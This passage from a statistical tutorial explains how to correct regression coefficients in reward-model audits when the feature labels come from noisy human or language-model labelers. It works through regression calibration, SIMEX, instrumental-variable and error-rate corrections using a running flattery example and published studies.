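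Rechecking only the responses where the reader and the labeler disagree is also risky. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* warns that this can cause problems that are not yet fully understood. One problem is that it misses the responses on which both are wrong. Suppose that among 1,000 responses the labeler is wrong on 100 and the reader on 50, including 20 on which both are wrong. Rechecking the disagreements corrects the reader's other 30 mistakes but leaves those 20, so the labeler appears to make only 80 mistakes. Responses that mislead both the reader and the labeler are the ones most likely to mislead a reward model too. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would show how common these shared mistakes are.

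### When the readers are wrong too

If the human labels are noisy, a correction based on them moves the estimate toward the coefficient that those labels would give, which is the true coefficient multiplied by the labels' reliability. More labels of the same quality make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias. Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025) studied this problem in *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* with 10,489 television ads and 14,164 human annotations, using features such as whether an ad tells a story.

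Overgoor and colleagues found that uncorrected coefficients from a language model's labels were sometimes closer to the estimated truth than those from human labels, especially for features on which people disagreed most. Standard label checks do not easily identify these cases. Their diagnostic treats both the human and the automatic labels as noisy measurements.

If the errors are independent, an auditor can apply the same idea using the earlier formula relating the correlation between two labels to their reliabilities. Suppose two equally reliable readers grade flattery on a scale and their grades correlate at 0.64. Each reader then has a reliability of 0.64. If the labeler's grades correlate with each reader's at 0.72, the labeler's reliability is 0.72²/0.64, or 0.81. A true effect of 1.0 would be estimated as 0.81 with the automatic labels and 0.64 with one reader's, so adjusting the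 automatic-label estimate toward the reader's would make it worse.

Auditors still need human labels. In an earlier version of the work, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (2025), labels from off-the-shelf models could produce significant effects in the opposite direction to those from human labels. A model trained on human labels revealed some effects that noise in those labels had hidden.

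A second independent reader makes it possible to estimate the true coefficient, using what economists call an instrumental variable. Overgoor and colleagues developed an estimator of this kind for responses with known outcomes. In its simplest form, such an estimator is

coefficient = covariance(second reader's label, reward) / covariance(second reader's label, first reader's label)

If the readers' errors are independent of each other and of both the true feature and the reward, they add nothing to either covariance. The numerator is then the true effect times the variance of the true feature, and the denominator is that variance, so the ratio equals the true effect.

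With yes-or-no labels the ratio is too large, because errors in such labels are always correlated with the true label. If each reader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and the prevalence is 30%, one reader's labels give an estimate of 0.87 for a true effect of 1.0, and the ratio gives 1.11. The true effect lies between the two estimates, so reporting both is more informative than choosing one.

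The assumption most likely to fail is that readers make mistakes independently. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that a related method requires coders' mistakes to be independent and the text to influence their labels only through the true label. A confident, well-written falsehood can mislead two careful readers in the same way, even if they never talk to each other.

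Replacing the second reader with a model makes it less plausible that the readers' errors are independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect labels and no reference labels. In one simulation that assumed independent errors, its 95% intervals contained the truth 94.8% of the time. Dell and Rambachan tested that assumption on congressional speeches about immigration by comparing labels that the same model gave with different prompts. The measured dependence was 8 to 20 times the threshold for rejecting independence.

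### When people disagree about the feature itself

Two careful readers may disagree about whether a compliment is flattery or ordinary politeness without either being mistaken, and more training may not settle it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small test with human annotators to separate this kind of ambiguity from a model's own errors. Its results on four educational tasks suggest that very high agreement is sometimes an unrealistic goal.

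Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, define the true label as the result of the procedure researchers would use with unlimited time and money. For a contested feature such as flattery, the auditor has to decide what that procedure is. A strict written rule makes labels more consistent, but the coefficient then applies to flattery as the rule defines it, which may not be what most people mean by it.

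The auditor could instead define the feature as the share of people who would call a response flattering. Disagreement between readers is then part of what the audit measures, and averaging several people's votes on each response makes the measurement more precise. If one person's vote has a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of that share, the average of five votes has a reliability of 5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.83.

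If two definitions are both reasonable, the auditor can report a coefficient for each. Farahat did something similar with job postings that didn't mention remote work, labeling them first by the employer's tick-box and then all as not remote. The corrected pay gaps were 0.136 and 0.138, so the choice hardly mattered. The definition could matter much more for the honesty coefficient that Revel and colleagues reported, which might be negative if readers count hedging as honest and positive if they count only factual accuracy.

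## How does regression calibration repair a coefficient?

Regression calibration uses a subsample that people have checked to correct the naive coefficient. It replaces each automatic label with the expected value of the true feature given that label. A "flattering" label, for example, becomes the probability that a response with that label really is flattering. The auditor then runs the usual regression on these values.

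The method comes from medical research, where diet is often measured by self-report. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) traces it to a 1982 paper by Prentice on survival times. Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman published an influential version for epidemiologists in 1989. In *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, Keogh, Shaw and colleagues (2020) present it and SIMEX as the two simpler corrections. STRATOS is an international initiative that gives statistical advice on observational studies.

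### The procedure

Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, also writing for STRATOS, give practical advice on each step. Applied to an audit, the procedure is:

1. In the validation subsample, fit a model that predicts the reference label from the automatic label and all the other regressors. Leave the reward out of this model.
2. Use the model to predict the true feature for every response in the dataset.
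3. Regress the reward on these predictions and the other regressors.
4. Bootstrap the whole procedure. Draw checked and unchecked responses at random with replacement, keeping the original number of each, and repeat the first three steps on the new sample. After at least 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the coefficients gives the confidence interval.

The running example has no other regressors, so the predictions are the shares of flattering responses among flagged responses (0.774) and unflagged responses (0.087). The average rewards of the two groups differ by 0.687. The naive regression divides this difference by 1, the gap between a "yes" label and a "no" label, and gets 0.69. The calibrated regression divides it by the gap between the predictions, which is also 0.687, and gets 1.0.

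The correction makes the estimated coefficient less precise. Suppose people check 200 of 10,000 responses, and the scores of otherwise similar responses again have a standard deviation of 2 points. Ordinary software would report a standard error of about 0.06 for the corrected coefficient, because it treats the predictions as exact. The true standard error is about 0.11, because 200 readings give only rough estimates of 0.774 and 0.087. That is still much smaller than 0.31, the standard error from the 200 checked responses alone. More automatic labels could reduce the corrected coefficient's standard error, but not below about 0.08 unless people also checked more responses.

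The bootstrap in the fourth step accounts for this uncertainty. Boe and colleagues simulated studies of 2,500 people, 250 of them in the validation subsample. The software's 95% intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time, and the bootstrap intervals 95.4%.

### Why the predictions work better than the labels

The predictions are still wrong about individual responses. In the running example, each response either flatters or doesn't, so none has a true value of 0.774. But among responses with a prediction of 0.774, the true values average exactly 0.774. Statisticians call this Berkson error, in which the true values scatter around the measurement rather than the reverse.

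Let X be the true feature, W its label and Z the other regressors. If the reward is linear in X and Z, and the labeling error is nondifferential, then

expected reward given W and Z = a + b × (expected X given W and Z) + c × Z

The true effect b is therefore the slope on the expected feature, and regression on a large enough sample recovers it. If the error were differential, the equation would need another term that depends on the label.

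In a logistic regression the same substitution is only approximate, because averaging the win probabilities of several responses does not give the win probability of an average response. In the earlier logistic example, labeling errors reduced a true effect of 1.0 in log-odds to 0.67 and one of 3.0 to 1.58. Calibration raises these estimates to 0.97 and 2.30, so the first is nearly correct but the second is still almost a quarter too small.

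Boe and colleagues say that the remaining bias is small if the effect is modest, the labeling error is small or the outcome is rare. Human choices between two responses are not rare outcomes, but most effects on them are modest. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found corresponds to a weight of only 0.24, and regression calibration would be a very good approximation at that size.

### Several features at once

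Go back to the reward model that rewards only quality. The quality label had a reliability of 0.6, and its noise gave flattery a false coefficient of 0.24. Flattery is one of the other regressors, so it belongs in the calibration model for quality. With both features measured from their averages, that model is

expected quality = 0.53 × quality label + 0.24 × flattery

The second term adjusts for the tendency of flattery to accompany quality. If the auditor leaves flattery out, the equation becomes 0.6 × quality label. That merely rescales the label, which can't change the coefficient of any other feature:

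| Regression | Coefficient of quality | Coefficient of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated without flattery in the calibration model | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated with flattery in the calibration model | 1.00 | 0 |
| True effects | 1.00 | 0 |

The middle row is dangerous because the quality coefficient looks much better while the false effect of flattery is untouched.

The opposite mistake is to use a variable in the calibration model and then drop it from the final regression. Boe and colleagues simulated both mistakes in a logistic regression with a true coefficient of 0.405. The estimate averaged 0.201 without correction and 0.407 with correct calibration. It averaged 0.366 when the calibration model omitted a variable, and 0.912, more than twice the true value, when only the final regression omitted it.

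An auditor could easily make this second mistake with length. Suppose word count helps predict whether a response is honest, and the reward model favors long responses. If the final regression omits word count, the honesty predictions pick up part of its effect on reward. Boe and colleagues allow the final regression to omit variables that provide no further information about the outcome once the true feature and the other regressors are known. Labels from a second prompt might qualify, and would make the predictions more precise.

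When several labels are noisy, the auditor predicts each true feature from all the labels together. Suppose flattery also has a reliability of 0.6, and the reward model penalizes it by 0.1. The naive coefficients are 0.55 for quality and 0.08 for flattery, and calibrating both features restores the true coefficients of 1.0 and −0.1. This is equivalent to multiplying the naive coefficients by the inverse of the mixture matrix M.

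In 1990 Rosner, Spiegelman and Willett corrected for error in several variables at once in an analysis of breast cancer and diet. The correction raised the relative risk for an extra 25 grams of alcohol from 1.33 to 1.62. For an extra 10 grams of saturated fat, the relative risk fell from 0.94 to 0.84, and its 95% interval widened from 0.83–1.06 to 0.59–1.20. They concluded that measurement error could not explain the failure to find a substantial harmful effect of fat.

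If the audit compares responses within pairs, the constant for each pair is also a regressor, so the auditor has to calibrate the difference between the two responses. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the labels differed in 284, and in those pairs the true features differed by an average of 0.31 in the same direction. Using 0.31 as the predicted difference in those pairs and zero in the others raises the naive coefficient from 0.31 to 1.0. Calibrating each response separately, with predicted values of 0.774 and 0.087, would raise it only to 0.31/0.687, or 0.45.

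### Probabilities from the labeler

Some labelers return a probability instead of a yes or no. If 80% of the responses given a probability of 0.8 have the feature, and likewise for every other value, the probabilities are calibrated and can go directly into the regression. Their error is then Berkson error, and the National Cancer Institute lists scores from a prediction equation as a common example of it. If the audit includes other regressors, the probabilities also have to be calibrated at each value of those regressors, for example separately for long and short responses. If the probabilities aren't calibrated, the auditor can use them as W in the first step of the procedure.

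Rounding a calibrated probability to a yes or no brings the bias back. Suppose a labeler gives 200 responses a 0.90 probability of having the feature, another 200 a probability of 0.45, and the remaining 600 a probability of 0.05. If the true effect is 1.0, regressing the reward on these probabilities gives a coefficient of 1.0. If the labeler rounds them, it flags only the first 200 responses. The feature is present in 90% of those and 15% of the rest, so the coefficient falls to the difference, 0.75. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's full probabilities, rather than only its top answer, can also affect the precision of later regressions with human labels.

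Drawing a random yes or no from each probability is worse than rounding, because each draw adds noise unrelated to the reward. An auditor might do this to reflect uncertainty about the labels, running the regression on many sets of random labels and pooling the results. In the example, the coefficient averages 0.54, and more draws would only make that average more precise.

Political scientists call a version of this procedure the method of composition, and use it for traits they can't observe directly, such as ideology. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show that it typically makes attenuation worse than ignoring the measurement error. They measured political knowledge with four factual questions from a 2024 US election survey, and estimated how strongly it predicts seeing voting as a duty. The ordinary regression gave a slope of 0.42, the method of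 composition 0.20, and their own correction 0.62. The true slope in the survey is unknown, but in their simulations, where the true slope was known, the method of composition did worse than no correction.

The problem arises because the draws ignore the outcome. A response with an uncertain label and a high reward is more likely to have a rewarded feature than a similar response with a low reward. Multiple imputation, a method for filling in missing data, accounts for this by drawing the true feature from a model that includes the outcome. Regression calibration instead requires leaving the outcome out of the model that predicts the feature.

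### Errors in the reference labels

Regression calibration can tolerate some errors by human readers. If readers grade a feature on a scale, and their errors average zero and are unrelated to everything else, the errors cancel out in the first step. The model for the reader's grade is then also the right model for the true grade, although estimating it takes more readings.

Errors in yes-or-no reference labels do not cancel in this way. If readers have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected coefficient in the running example is 1.11, the same overestimate as with two readers and an instrumental variable.

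Readers who share the labeler's mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose they repeat half of its errors, accepting 35 of the 70 false alarms and 30 of the 60 misses, and make no errors of their own. The labeler then looks more accurate than it is, and the corrected coefficient reaches only 0.81. Kipnis, Carroll and colleagues note in *Implications of a new dietary measurement error model* that the standard method requires the errors in detailed food records to be uncorrelated with those in the questionnaires they are used to correct. In *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an 'Alloyed Gold Standard'*, Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997) derive the bias that an imperfect reference causes in regression calibration.

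### Repeated labels and the reliability ratio

If random errors in a reference grade are harmless, a second automatic label might replace the grade. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe this approach for repeated measurements of a graded feature. The auditor regresses the second label on the first label and the other regressors, then uses the fitted regression as the calibration model. With one mismeasured feature, this gives the same corrected coefficient as dividing the naive coefficient by the first label's slope in that regression. If there are no other regressors, that slope is the first label's reliability.

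Tribbia (2026) applied this division to simulated users of a language model in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*. The simulation set the effect of model quality on the log-odds of using the product at 1.0. Each user's exposure to quality depended on how they split their time among tasks, and Tribbia measured that split with error from early usage. The uncorrected estimate was 0.876. Early and later usage correlated at 0.861, so the corrected estimate was 0.876/0.861, or 1.017. Tribbia calls the division a first-order approximation because the statistical model is nonlinear, and warns that it may overcorrect when the nonlinearity is stronger.

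Most audit features are yes-or-no, and for these features dividing by the reliability overcorrects even in a linear regression. In the running example, two labels with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.48, which is the reliability. Dividing 0.69 by 0.48 gives 1.43, well above the true effect of 1.0. The correct divisor is 0.687, which the auditor can't obtain from the correlation between the labels alone.

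The errors in repeated labels also have to be independent. Suppose a feature has a true variance of 1, and the labeler adds systematic error with a variance of 0.3 and run-to-run noise with a variance of 0.2. The reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67, but two runs correlate at 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, because they share the systematic error. If the true coefficient is 1, the naive estimate is 0.67, and dividing it by 0.87 gives 0.77, which removes less than a third of the bias.

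Keogh and White point out that repeated measurements cannot reveal how strongly their errors are correlated. They suggest trying several values. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two equally reliable labels, then

reliability = (correlation between the labels − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

In the example, an assumed ρ of 0 gives a corrected coefficient of 0.77, a ρ of 0.3 gives 0.82, the true ρ of 0.6 gives 1.0, and a ρ of 0.7 gives 1.2. The corrected coefficient depends heavily on ρ, which the auditor has to guess. Using two different models instead of two runs of the same model may lower ρ, but probably not to zero, since different models often make the same mistakes.

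### Splitting the indicators or the sample

Jerzak and Jessee get two measurements of a trait by splitting the questions about it into two halves. An auditor could do the same by asking the labeler ten questions about flattery and making one score from each half. Researchers usually rescale such scores to a variance of 1, which undoes part of the attenuation. Jerzak and Jessee therefore divide the slope for a half-score by the square root of the correlation between the halves, rather than by the correlation itself. Their corrected estimate for political knowledge was 0.62, about half the 1.27 from a standard instrumental-variable correction that did not account for the rescaling.

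*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, August 2026) proposes a method that needs neither reference labels nor a second label for the same text. The researcher randomly splits the texts into two halves and matches each text in the first half with the most similar one in the second. If the matched texts have similar true features and independent labeling errors, the match's label can serve as an instrument, replacing the second reader's label in the earlier formula.

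When Canen and Enamorado reanalyzed speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects of gendered language grew by 50% to 100%. In simulations with 20,000 texts, a true coefficient of −2 and high independent noise, the method's typical error was 0.33. When they then made the labeler misunderstand the feature in a way that affected every text, the typical error rose to 1.43, almost the naive regression's 1.50.

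This second simulation is probably closer to an audit by a language model, because a labeler is likely to make the same mistake on two similar responses. Canen and Enamorado acknowledge that using one pretrained model for both labels can violate their assumption. In their main interpretation, the method corrects for random variation in a model's output and takes the model's average judgment as the truth. Revel and colleagues used temperature 0, which leaves little such variation to correct.

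Reward scores create another difficulty when matches are similar but not identical. In that case, the proof requires that the text give no information about the part of the score that the feature leaves unexplained. But a reward model calculates its score from the text, so the text determines that part completely. If similar responses share a length or style that the reward model favors, the match's label can pick up that property's effect.

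*Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (Yang, McFowland and colleagues, 2020) uses several predictions of the same feature as instruments for one another. The predictions come from the trees of a random forest, an algorithm that combines many simple decision rules. The method uses a sample with known true values to discard trees whose errors appear to be correlated. An auditor with a validation subsample could screen pairs of labelers in a similar way, but would already have the data for ordinary calibration.

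### When the errors follow the reward

Calibration with perfect reference labels still fails if the labeling errors are differential. In an earlier variation of the running example, the 60 flattering responses that the labeler missed scored 0.5 points higher than the 240 it caught, and the naive coefficient fell to 0.575. The validation subsample gives the same two shares as before, so calibration still divides by 0.687 and gives 0.84 instead of the true 1.0.

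Calibration can increase the bias. In the example where the 70 false alarms were the only warm responses and the reward model rewarded only warmth, the naive regression gave a false effect of 0.23 for flattery. Dividing by 0.687 raises it to 0.33. Calibration rests on the assumption that labeling errors have diluted the coefficient, so it enlarges the naive coefficient even when the effect is false. As with fluency earlier, an accurate warmth label would remove the false effect, but only if both the calibration model and the final regression include it.

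The validation subsample allows a partial check. Among responses with the same reference label and the same values of the other regressors, the automatic label should not predict the reward. But readers would have to check many responses to test this. In a sample of 200, they would find about 48 flattering responses that the labeler caught and 12 that it missed. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average rewards would be about 0.65, larger than the 0.5 points the auditor is looking for. Even with 1,300 checked responses, the auditor would detect a difference of that size only about half the time.

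Keogh and White recommend multiple imputation when errors may be differential, because its model for the true feature includes the outcome and so can account for how the errors depend on it. To fit that model, an auditor needs reference labels for responses across the whole range of rewards. Repeated automatic labels are not enough, because the auditor can't use them to measure how the labeler's systematic errors change with the reward.

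## How does simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) work, and when does it fail?

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, estimates what a coefficient would be with no labeling error. It adds random errors to the labels in known amounts, measures how the coefficient changes, and extends that trend back to zero error. SIMEX needs only the size of the original labeling errors, whereas regression calibration replaces each automatic label with a prediction of the true feature.

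### The procedure

For a feature measured on a scale, the auditor first estimates the variance of the labeling errors, usually from responses that people have checked. Call that amount of error one dose. The labels already contain one dose, and the procedure adds more:

1. Choose several amounts of extra error, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 doses.
2. For each amount λ, add noise to every label: new label = label + √λ × (standard deviation of the errors) × (random draw from a standard normal distribution).
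3. Run the usual regression on the new labels. Repeat this with fresh noise, perhaps 100 times, and average the coefficients.
4. Plot the averages against λ, with the naive coefficient at λ = 0, and fit a curve.
5. Read the curve at λ = −1. The total error is 1 + λ doses, so this is the point of no error.

*Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) uses these four amounts, 100 repetitions of each, and a quadratic curve. This requires 400 regressions but no relabeling. Free software by Lederer and Seibold, described in *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models*, automates the procedure.

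The auditor can compute standard errors with a formula, the jackknife (leaving out one response at a time) or the bootstrap. If the auditor estimated the error variance from a checked subsample, the bootstrap should resample that subsample too, as in regression calibration.

The main attraction of SIMEX is that it works with almost any kind of regression. *Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error* (2021) points out that SIMEX builds on whatever standard estimate the analyst would have used anyway.

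### The choice of curve

Suppose a feature has a variance of 1, its labeling errors have a variance of 0.5, and its true slope is 1.0. With λ extra doses the slope is 1 / (1.5 + 0.5λ), so an auditor would find slopes of 0.667, 0.5 and 0.4 at zero, one and two extra doses. The estimate at λ = −1 depends on the curve:

- A straight line through the first two slopes gives 0.83.
- A quadratic gives 0.90.
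- A rational curve, of the form a + b/(c + λ), gives 1.0.

The rational curve is correct because the attenuation formula has that form. But the quadratic also passes exactly through all three slopes, and the two curves differ mainly where there are no data. Measuring the slope at five amounts of error instead of three would not help, because the quadratic would still give 0.90.

The wrong curve does more harm when the labels are noisier:

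| Reliability of the label | Naive slope | Straight line | Quadratic | Rational curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

*Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) favors a quadratic extrapolation curve over a straight line. It adds that SIMEX converges to the true value if the curve has exactly the right form and the error variance is known.

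The rational curve is sometimes risky because it can magnify small irregularities. If the third slope in the example were 0.41 instead of 0.40, the quadratic estimate would rise by only 0.01, but the rational estimate would rise from 1.00 to 1.08.

### Yes-or-no features

An auditor can't add a little noise to a yes-or-no label, but can change some labels at random. Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, developed this version, called MC-SIMEX. It starts from the misclassification matrix, which for the running example is

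| | Truly flattering | Truly not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled flattering | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Labeled not flattering | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The auditor adds one dose of error by treating the labels as the truth and mislabeling them at the same rates, which changes 20% of the "flattering" labels to "not flattering" and 10% of the "not flattering" labels to "flattering". The new labels contain two doses of error, which corresponds to multiplying the matrix by itself. In general, λ extra doses correspond to raising the matrix to the power 1 + λ (*Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering*, 2019).

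The matrix can also be raised to a fractional power. Raising it to the power of one half gives a matrix that, applied twice, has the same effect as the original. Here, that matrix changes 10.9% of the "flattering" labels and 5.4% of the others. For a yes-or-no feature, such a matrix exists as long as the labeler is better than guessing.

One extra dose raises the number of flagged responses only from 310 to 317, but the number of flagged responses that really are flattering falls from 240 to 198. The coefficients at zero, one and two extra doses are 0.687, 0.475 and 0.330. The true effect is 1.0. Extrapolating with a quadratic gives 0.97, and extrapolating with a log-linear curve (a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the coefficients) gives 0.99. The log-linear curve does well because each dose multiplies the coefficient by nearly the same number, about 0.69.

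Both curves do much worse on rare features. For the feature that 1% of responses have, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the coefficients are 0.44, 0.26 and 0.17. The quadratic recovers 0.72 from these, and the log-linear curve recovers 0.70. Each extra dose adds many false alarms to a small flagged group, so the coefficient doesn't fall by a constant factor.

Comparisons within pairs are even harder to correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the naive coefficient was 0.31. Adding one extra round of error to each response lowers it to 0.17, and adding two lowers it to 0.11. Extrapolating from these values gives 0.53 with the quadratic and 0.52 with the log-linear curve, only about half of the true effect. Revel and colleagues compared responses within pairs and included several rare features in their audit, so a standard SIMEX correction could have left much of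 the bias in place.

An auditor could work out the right extrapolation curve from the error rates and the feature's prevalence, but those same numbers are enough to calculate the corrected coefficient without simulation.

### Tests on features made by machine learning

Yang, Adomavicius and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both versions of SIMEX on variables like those classifiers produce. They simulated 5,000 observations and extrapolated with a quadratic curve throughout. When the reliability was 0.8 and the true coefficient was 2, SIMEX raised the estimate from 1.60 to 1.95 in a linear regression and from 1.45 to 1.91 in a logistic one. In a Poisson regression, which is used for counts, it raised the estimate only from 1.34 to 1.65.

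For a yes-or-no feature with a prevalence of 30% and a true coefficient of 3, MC-SIMEX's results depended heavily on the classifier's accuracy. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, MC-SIMEX raised the linear estimate from 1.60 to 2.56. Extrapolating with a log-linear curve would have given about 2.7. With a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.60, barely better than guessing, MC-SIMEX raised the estimate from 0.28 to only 0.76.

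Yang and colleagues also compared SIMEX with regression calibration. In a logistic regression with a smaller error, SIMEX corrected an estimate of 1.75 to 2.00, and calibration to 1.97. The difference is also small in the running example. When labeling errors reduce the estimate of a true effect from 3.0 in log-odds to 1.58, calibration raises it to 2.30 and MC-SIMEX to about 2.39.

They then applied the methods to three real datasets in which they knew the true values of the feature. These are the results of the linear regressions:

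| Outcome | Feature made by machine learning | Coefficient with true values | Naive coefficient | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a TripAdvisor review got a "helpful" vote | Positive sentiment | −0.069 | −0.046 | −0.068 |
| Number of comments on a Facebook post | Positive sentiment | −0.736 | −0.479 | −0.713 |
| Share of a crowdfunding goal raised | Organizer's age in years | −0.0035 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

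The first two corrections worked very well, although the standard error for TripAdvisor rose from 0.010 to 0.016. For the third, a face-recognition service had guessed organizers' ages from photos, and the correlation between guessed and real ages was only 0.33. The naive coefficient was much smaller than its standard error of 0.0009, so its sign was weak evidence of the effect's sign. SIMEX usually can't correct a wrong sign in a regression on one noisy feature. Adding noise moves the coefficient toward zero, so extending the trend back to zero measurement error moves it further from zero on the same side.

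The guessed ages were also compressed, rising by only 0.36 years for each real year. Language models may compress their scores in a similar way when they give nearly every response a 7 or an 8 out of 10. In a simulation, the labels rose by half a unit for each true unit and contained noise. The naive estimate was 1.94, close to the true value of 2, because the compression doubled the coefficient and the noise halved it. SIMEX corrected only for the noise and raised the estimate to 2.92.

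Yang and colleagues suggest first using the checked records to stretch the labels back to the true scale. In this simulation, this gave an estimate of 1.46, still further from the truth than the naive estimate, and they concluded that correction cannot resolve the bias in such cases. But the stretched labels had a reliability of 0.5, at which a quadratic curve recovers only three-quarters of the effect. The rational curve would have given about 2, so the choice of curve probably caused the error.

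Later comparisons are less favorable to SIMEX. *Correcting Bias in Regression Models with Data-Mined Variables* classified product reviews as positive or negative and simulated an outcome on which the true effect was 2. MC-SIMEX raised the linear estimate from 0.70 to 1.37. When only 10% of the reviews were negative, it raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.43. A direct correction based on labeled reviews gave 2.04 and 2.30 in the same two cases. The regression also included an accurately measured control with a true coefficient of 1. Errors in the sentiment labels had inflated its coefficient to 1.33, and MC-SIMEX lowered it only to 1.25.

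A correction can also increase an estimate's uncertainty by more than it reduces its bias. In the 2020 work on random forests, Yang and colleagues used a classifier's predictions of whether a tumor was malignant. The true coefficient was 0.5. Over 100 simulations, the naive estimate averaged 0.463 and the MC-SIMEX estimate averaged 0.519. But the standard error rose from 0.014 to 0.059, and a combined measure of bias and imprecision nearly doubled. The classifier was already accurate, and only 50 test cases were available for estimating its error rates.

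### When the added errors differ from the real ones

SIMEX adds noise that is unrelated to the reward, the other features, and the errors in other labels. If the labeler's own errors are related to any of these, extrapolating the trend gives the wrong value.

SIMEX can make the bias worse when the labeling errors are correlated with the reward. In the earlier fluency example, the labeler partly mistook fluency for helpfulness and the reward model rewarded only fluency, so helpfulness got a false coefficient of 0.33. If an auditor correctly measures the total error variance as 0.5 and applies SIMEX with a quadratic curve, the false coefficient rises to 0.45.

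SIMEX can make the estimate of another regressor's coefficient worse when the measurement errors are correlated with that regressor. Yang and colleagues proved this for linear regression and illustrated it with predicted house prices, whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 with an accurately measured control. The control's true coefficient was 1.0, the naive estimate was 0.48, and the SIMEX estimate was 0.40.

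In an audit, the control might be length. Suppose the reward rises by one point per unit of flattery and doesn't depend on length. Flattery and length are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The labeler overrates flattery in long responses, so its errors, which have a variance of 0.5, correlate with length at 0.42. If two responses have the same flattery label, the longer one is probably less flattering, so the regression shows a false penalty of 0.21 per unit of length. The noise that SIMEX adds makes the flattery label less informative, which shrinks this penalty. Extrapolating back to zero error therefore makes the penalty larger, 0.29 with a quadratic curve.

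The halo example leads to a similar problem. There the reward depended only on helpfulness, but a shared impression of each response shifted its helpfulness and honesty labels together. An auditor who knows the variance of each label's errors but not how they are correlated would add independent noise to the two labels. These are the results with a quadratic curve:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
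|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| SIMEX with independent noise | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| SIMEX with noise correlated like the real errors | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| True effects | 1.00 | 0 |

SIMEX with independent noise happens to give the right coefficient for helpfulness, but it increases the false penalty for honesty by about 70%. If a halo caused the honesty penalty that Revel and colleagues found, it would have made that penalty look larger. SIMEX with correlated noise reduces the false penalty, and the part that remains comes from the quadratic curve.

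SIMEX can also fail when the auditor misjudges the size of the errors. In the example with a true slope of 1.0 and an error variance of 0.5, assuming a variance of 0.25 gives a corrected slope of 0.80, even with the right curve. Assuming 0.75 gives 1.33, so overestimating the variance biases the slope more than underestimating it by the same amount. An auditor who measures error by running the same labeler twice will usually underestimate it, because the labeler's systematic errors appear in both runs.

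A single error variance may also miss differences between responses, for example if the labeler is less accurate on long ones. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) points to empirical SIMEX, a modified version for cases where the error variance differs between items and each item has repeated measurements.

### Many features at once

To correct several features together, the auditor has to add errors to all their labels that vary and correlate like the real ones. *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018) develops a version of SIMEX for regressions with very many variables, and it assumes that the full covariance matrix of the errors is known. For 19 graded features, as in the audit by Revel and colleagues, that matrix contains 19 variances and 171 covariances.

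An auditor who treats each label separately needs 38 error rates for 19 yes-or-no features. Describing how the errors occur together is much harder, because the features have 524,288 possible combinations, and a full misclassification matrix would need a row and a column for each. In practice the auditor would have to simplify, perhaps by modeling correlated errors only between pairs of related features. People would also have to check both features in each pair on the same responses to see which errors coincide.

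The right extrapolation curve is also harder to find with several noisy features, because the simple rational curve is no longer exact even in a linear regression. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) applied MC-SIMEX to features that a model had detected in profile photos, and found that some coefficients responded to added error in complex ways.

An auditor with enough reference labels to supply all this information can use those labels more directly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues see no advantage in SIMEX when researchers have hand-labeled data. SIMEX is more useful when the auditor has only a labeler's published error rates and can't access the checked records behind them.

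The first half of the procedure is also useful without any reference labels. Revel and colleagues could randomly change 5% of their harmlessness labels, rerun the regression and see whether the coefficients for honesty and coherence move. A large change would show that those coefficients depend on how accurately GPT-4-turbo labeled harmlessness. A small change would be only limited reassurance, because random changes don't reproduce the errors that a halo effect causes.

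## How can known error rates be used to correct a coefficient?

An auditor may know a labeler's error rates without having checked any of the audited responses, for example because the labeler's developer published its sensitivity and specificity. If the errors are nondifferential and the published rates hold for the audited responses, the auditor can correct the coefficient of a single yes-or-no feature using those two rates and the share of responses that the labeler flags.

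### From the flagged share to the true effect

The flagged responses are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

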